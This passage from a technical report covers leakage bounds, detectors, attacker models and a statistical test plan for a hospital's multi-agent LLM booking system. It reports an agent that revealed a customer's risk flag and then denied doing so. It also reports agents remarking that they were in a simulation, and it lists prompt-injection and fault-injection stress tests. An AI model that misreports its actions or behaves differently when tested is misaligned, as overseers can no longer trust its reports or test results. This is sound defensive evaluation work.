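Their own assumptions lead to a much smaller limit. Let Tᵢ be the information that Oᵢ reveals about all the secrets up to that point. Then

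Tᵢ = I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) + I(Oᵢ; S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁ | Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁

The first term is at most the agent's own budget. The second is at most Tᵢ₋₁, because agent *i* has no information about earlier secrets except what the previous output contained. Adding up the steps gives

T_N ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N

The five agents can therefore reveal at most 0.5 bits, and the theory gives no reason to guard the first agent more strictly than the last.

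The experiments don't establish exponential growth either. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on medical questions, estimated leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. But this measure averages how much each agent's output revealed about its own secret, whereas the theorem concerns how much the final output reveals about all the agents' secrets. The secrets in this test were also technical data, such as embeddings of private prompts, not facts about patients.

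Asif and Amiri show that training can reduce the leakage they measured. They penalized each agent for outputs that depended on its secret, which lowered the estimated leakage to 0.06 with two agents and 0.14 with five. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by six percentage points in both cases. The estimates come from a small neural network trained to find the dependence, so a low value may mean only that this network failed to find it. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a hospital that rents a model doesn't have.

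For the hospital, the main obstacle is the assumption that secrets are independent, because the medical file and the diary both reflect the same treatment. One agent might tell the optician that the patient is busy on Tuesdays in "A weeks", and another might mention which weeks those are. The optician needs both answers to work out whether the patient is free next Tuesday. Separate budgets can't detect this, so the hospital needs a joint account of everything the optician receives.

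### Whether anyone can limit what an observer infers

Xie and Li state that no defence can prove a limit on leakage to an observer with unlimited computing power and arbitrary background knowledge. Any harmless message could supply the fact that such an observer was missing. If the optician's receptionist has seen the patient in the cancer ward on a Tuesday, one refused appointment may confirm a suspicion.

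The hospital can still limit how far its own messages change an observer's belief, even though the objection is right about what the observer may end up believing. Suppose that P(*m* | C) and P(*m* | not C) differ by at most a factor of *r* for every message *m* the hospital might send. By Bayes' rule, one message can then multiply or divide the odds of chemotherapy by at most *r*, whatever the odds were before. With *r* = 2, odds of 1 to 19 become at most 2 to 19, a probability of 9.5%. With its ratio of 40, the pattern of absences raised the same odds to 40 to 19, a probability of 68%.

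Differential privacy applies this idea to databases. It requires that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any answer. The guarantee suits statistics about many patients, but an appointment has to depend heavily on one patient's record. Lahjouji and Colaco mention a refinement called Pufferfish that lets a designer choose what to protect. The designer names pairs of facts that an observer must not be able to tell apart, such as having and not having chemotherapy, and lists the assumptions about background knowledge under which the limit should hold. For each such assumption θ, it requires

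P(*m* | C, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(*m* | not C, θ)

and the same with C and "not C" exchanged. Here e^ε plays the part of *r*. The assumptions matter because background knowledge can change the ratio, as it did for the retired patient whose absences had a ratio of 800.

Even when each message is limited in how much it can reveal, the leaks add up. Ten messages, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, can multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if they are independent within each group, raising the probability from 5% to 98%. A limit on message size caps the information in a message regardless of what the recipient already knows, but one bit is enough to reveal whether a patient is having chemotherapy.

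The surest approach is to make the message independent of the secret. If the hospital gives chemotherapy only on Tuesdays, it could stop offering any patient a Tuesday fitting. The absence of Tuesdays would then have a ratio of 1 for every observer, including the receptionist, no matter how many appointments the optician arranged. However, most patients would lose a day of appointments they could have used.

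Lahjouji and Colaco rank combined answers and inference across sessions as the risks with the least protection in their survey. They recommend information-flow control because it is the only mechanism they found that covers both. But it stops helping once a hospital authorizes an appointment, and the hospital then needs uniform rules and a record of what each observer has already received.

None of this protects a fact that nobody thought to name. A shop that has budgets for names and card numbers may have none for pregnancy, so its agent could reveal a customer's pregnancy through a list of purchases. Need-to-know helps even without a list of secrets, because an agent that reports loyalty points has no reason to open the purchase list.

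## Testing whether a compartment holds

Before the hospital lets its agents handle real bookings, someone has to sign off the system. Testing each agent separately isn't enough, because agents that behave well alone can still leak information in combination. Reid and colleagues recommend using a sandbox, a closed copy of the working environment, to test all the agents together as they will run in practice, adding agents and permitted actions gradually. They also suggest deliberately causing faults where agents hand over work, such as a missing subagent or a garbled message. They note that there is still no standard for evaluating systems of several agents. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea have published findings from testing single agents for leaks in routine office work.

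### The procedure

A test for both stated and inferred secrets has seven steps:

1. List the protected facts and the observers who must not learn them. For each observer and channel, write down what may pass.
2. Fill the private records with invented values that software can recognize.
3. Record every channel, including tool arguments, memory, logs and stored files.
4. Run matched cases, in pairs that are identical except for the secret.
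5. Have several attackers guess the secret, once from the public output alone and once with the internal messages as well.
6. Score whether the agents completed the task in those same runs.
7. Have people check a sample of the automatic verdicts.

For the second step, El Yagoubi and colleagues plant three kinds of value: unique marker strings, fakes in a realistic format such as a valid-looking social security number, and plausible statements in ordinary language. For the hospital, such a statement might be "has infusions every second Tuesday". Testers can also use the markers to check whether the recording works, by putting one in a message that is allowed to carry it. If the marker doesn't appear in the record, a clean result on that channel isn't evidence that nothing leaked.

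The rules from the first step have to become questions that a person or a model can answer consistently. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) uses between 5 and 15 factual criteria for each task. "No API keys were disclosed in any email" (an API key is a password for software) leaves less to interpretation than "No sensitive information was disclosed". In one scenario, an agent reads customer records and posts requests to two outside partners. The delivery company needs the customer's name and address but not the contract plan. The other partner needs the plan but not the name, so each partner has its own criteria.

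The test checked what the agent sent, not what it reported sending. The difference matters because one agent revealed an internal risk flag to a customer and then said it hadn't.

The matched cases keep attackers from guessing the secret from an unrelated difference between cases. If the chemotherapy patients in a test also have longer files than the others, an attacker can guess the treatment from the length of a summary, and the testers can't tell whether the summary's content also revealed it.

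### What each detector misses

El Yagoubi and colleagues compared their detectors on 1,000 passages:

| Detector | Leaks found | Harmless passages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exact markers | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Markers and known formats | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Model judge alone | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

Exact markers miss almost everything because agents usually reword what they pass on. (The paper's text puts the judge's own false alarms at 4.8%, and adding detectors shouldn't reduce them, so the last two rows may differ less than they appear to.)

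The figures imply that about half of these passages contained leaks, but in a system that seldom leaks, most flags will be false. If 10 of 1,000 passages contain a leak, the three detectors together will find about 9 of them and also flag about 48 harmless passages, and someone has to read all 57. A tester can also change how readily the judge flags a passage. At the most sensitive setting tried, it missed 2.8% of leaks and wrongly flagged 12.4% of harmless passages. At the least sensitive, it missed 21.3% and wrongly flagged 1.2%. The sensitive setting is better for a sign-off, because missing a leak is worse than reading some extra passages.

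Judges can be much less accurate than this on whole tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, compared two model judges with human reviewers on tasks involving leaks and fraud. The judges disagreed with the humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In a later exercise, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports disagreement on 18% of safety scores. In some of those cases the judge was too strict, counting an agent as leaking when it had only read a sensitive record. Under need-to-know, reading a record without needing it is also a violation, so a test should score access and disclosure separately.

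A detector that examines passages one at a time will miss a secret that only a combination of messages reveals. Attackers that guess the secret can find such leaks, but a weak attacker understates them. On the same unprotected messages, Xu and colleagues measured an excess attacker accuracy of 32.7 percentage points with Mistral-7B, 54.2 with Phi-3-mini and 67.3 with Gemma-7B. Testing with Mistral-7B alone would have shown about half the leakage measured with Gemma-7B.

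For their main results, they used five attackers and reported the most successful:

- a classifier that counts words;
- a classifier that uses vectors representing the meaning of the text;
- a model that scores how well the messages fit each possible secret;
- a language model that sees a few solved examples;
- an attacker that knows the policy and also sees refusals, failures and the type of each message.

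The best of five attackers' scores will be slightly too high if chance helped the winner. A tester can avoid this by choosing the best attacker on one set of cases and measuring its accuracy on another.

### Results that look better or worse than they should

Testers often generate invented patients from a few sentence templates. If an attacker trains on the same templates that appear in the test, it may recognize the wording and make the leakage look worse than it is. A filter tuned on those templates looks safer than it is. In *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows*, replacing every sentence pattern lowered a classifier's excess accuracy on redacted messages from 73.8 to 66.3 points. Familiar phrasing therefore explained only a little of its success, although the facts still used the same vocabulary. Each template should appear in either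 training or the test, not both.

One-turn tests can miss leaks in systems that converse. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a social network of agents and found privacy violations in 45.30% of cases with OpenAI models, compared with 19.95% on an existing single-turn benchmark. The two tests differ in more than length, so conversation may not explain the whole increase. Sharma and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same tasks with one turn and with six. Conversation could add leaks because evasive answers prompt more pointed questions. *Say Something Else* (2026) measures this risk by continuing each conversation after the first reply. Reid and colleagues recommend stress tests with interactions about as long as the real task.

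Priyanshu and colleagues also found that agents were eight times as likely to disclose something sensitive after seeing another agent do so. A test should therefore include some runs in which one agent has already disclosed sensitive information.

Memory needs a separate test because a note can be harmless when an agent writes it and forbidden a month later. The tester stores a note with a fixed lifetime, moves the system's clock past the note's expiry, and has an agent try to read, forward and log it. Baek and colleagues ran most of their tools on local servers, where they could set the timestamps. With a similar setup, the hospital could simulate three months of bookings in an afternoon.

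An agent that fails its task early can appear safe because it never reaches the step where it might leak. In the exercise that the Singapore AI Safety Institute describes, the weakest model met only 7.1% of the task criteria in the Korean runs, and 82% of the safety checks never applied. It passed 59.6% of the checks that did apply. A report should therefore give the safety score alongside the share of checks that never applied.

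Measures of task success can also be misleading. *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* includes a test in which the sender only confirmed receipt. Two receiving models that had to choose from fixed answers still appeared to complete about 90% of the tasks, but an exact check found that the messages met only 33.8% of the receiver's requirements. Task success also doesn't show that the data was safe. In one of Baek and colleagues' scenarios, two models met every task criterion in every run on the Singapore system, but none of those runs was fully safe.

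Agents may behave differently if they recognize a test. Seah and colleagues saw some agents remark that they were in a simulation, and the Singapore institute lists email addresses such as bob@example.com among the signs that give a test away. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, reports that applications may protect data inconsistently across languages and from one attempt to the next, so the hospital should test in the languages its patients use.

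### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the true leak rate is *p* and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no leaks in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If no leaks occur, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the leak rate is 2.95% after 100 runs and 0.30% after 1,000, or roughly 3/*n* after *n* runs. If the hospital makes 10,000 bookings a year, 1,000 clean runs are still compatible with about 30 leaks a year. A single leak in the 1,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

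The formula assumes that the detector catches every leak. If it catches only a share of them, the limit has to be divided by that share. The table does this with the detection rates from El Yagoubi and colleagues:

| Clean runs | Limit if the detector catches every leak | All three detectors (93.4%) | Exact markers only (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.2% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.32% | 3.7% |
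| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.11% | 1.2% |

A thousand clean runs with a marker search are weaker evidence than a hundred with a good judge.

Repeating a case also provides less information than testing a new one. If a tester runs 100 invented patients ten times each, and each patient's ten runs all have the same result, the 1,000 runs provide no more information than 100. Runs without the secret don't count at all, because a patient who isn't having chemotherapy can't have that fact leaked.

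Guessing tests need a different calculation, because even a blind guess is sometimes right. Let *d* be the share of cases in which the attacker is right with the internal messages and wrong without them, or the reverse. If the true excess is zero, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*d*/*n*)

With *d* = 20%, the margin is 6.2 percentage points for 200 cases and 2.8 for 1,000. A test on 200 cases could therefore measure no excess even if the real excess were about six points. When several cases share a template, Xu and colleagues estimate the margin by resampling whole templates instead of single cases, so that similar cases don't make the result look too certain.

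More runs reduce the uncertainty about the attackers in the test but provide no information about attackers that nobody tried. The next attacker may be a stronger model, or a receptionist who knows how cancer clinics schedule treatment, and neither is a random draw from the five tested. Xu and colleagues therefore limit their privacy claims to the attackers they used. Logs make the problem worse because a future model can read messages that the hospital stored years earlier. The hospital can at least run new attackers on its old test transcripts without rerunning the agents.

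The results also apply only to the system tested. Baek and colleagues ran the same scenarios on two systems that the Singapore and Korean institutes built independently. On one set of scenarios, the best model was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of runs on the Singapore system and 35.0% on the Korean one. A new model or framework version is therefore a reason to test again.

### A test plan for the hospital

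The protected fact is that the patient has chemotherapy every second Tuesday. The observers are the orchestrator, the calendar agent, the optician's booking agent and a contractor who reads the ordinary logs. The optician may learn the patient's name and one appointment time.

In the main test, both patients in each pair are unavailable on the same Tuesdays, one for chemotherapy and the other for physiotherapy. The appointments should then give no clue to the reason, so an attacker who sees only the appointments should guess correctly about half the time. In the test of repeated bookings, one patient in each pair has chemotherapy and the other has no regular commitment, because the pattern of dates could itself reveal the treatment. The pass marks are examples, and the hospital should set its own before it sees the results.

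| Test | What the hospital runs | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A marker in a permitted place on every channel | Every marker appears in the record |
| Single bookings | 1,000 pairs, each with different invented patients | No confirmed leak in the 1,000 chemotherapy runs |
| Guessing | Five attackers, trained and chosen on 600 of those pairs and tested on the other 400 | Upper limit of the excess below 5 points |
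| Repeated bookings | 200 pairs with 12 bookings each, where the optician's agent bases each question on earlier answers | Upper limit of the excess below 10 points, and accuracy from the appointments alone below 60% |
| Expired memory | 300 attempts to use a note after its lifetime | None succeeds |
| Faults and attacks | 300 chemotherapy runs with injected instructions, missing agents or a compacted context | No confirmed leak |
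| Usefulness | All ordinary bookings above | At least 95% correct, with under 2% of safety checks never applying |

The second condition for repeated bookings covers what the appointments themselves reveal, which excess attacker accuracy leaves out.

When a test fails, the records usually show where the fact escaped:

| Observed failure | Likely cause | Control to change |
|---|---|---|
| A marker from the medical file appears in the calendar agent's context | The framework copies the whole conversation or shares its state | Pass a short written brief and separate the agents' state |
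| No marker appears, but attackers guess the reason from the wording | An agent paraphrases the reason or adds a helpful explanation | Have ordinary code fill a fixed format with authorized fields |
| Attackers guess from refusals, length or the type of message | The secret affects which form the agent chooses | Choose the form before reading the secret and refuse in the same way for every patient |
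| Messages are clean but the logs leak | The logs contain reasoning or full tool results | Keep detailed logs inside the compartment |
| Single bookings pass but repeated ones fail | The monitor judges each answer separately | Keep one account for each patient and observer, and limit the number of answers |
| The appointments alone reveal the treatment | The authorized release is too informative | Change the release, for example by offering no patient a Tuesday |
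| An agent reads an expired note | The monitor checks permission only when an agent writes | Check the lifetime at every read, and delete expired notes |
| Leaks begin after compaction | The summary lost a label or an instruction | Store labels and limits outside the summary |
| An injected instruction causes a leak | One agent can read strangers' text, reach the secret and send messages | Separate reading from acting, and remove permissions |
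| Nothing leaks, but many bookings fail | Label creep, or messages too vague to use | Authorize the specific field that the receiver lacks |

After changing a control, the hospital should repeat the whole plan, because closing one channel may cause the same fact to leak through another. It should use new invented patients, because the old ones influenced the repair and passing with them proves little.
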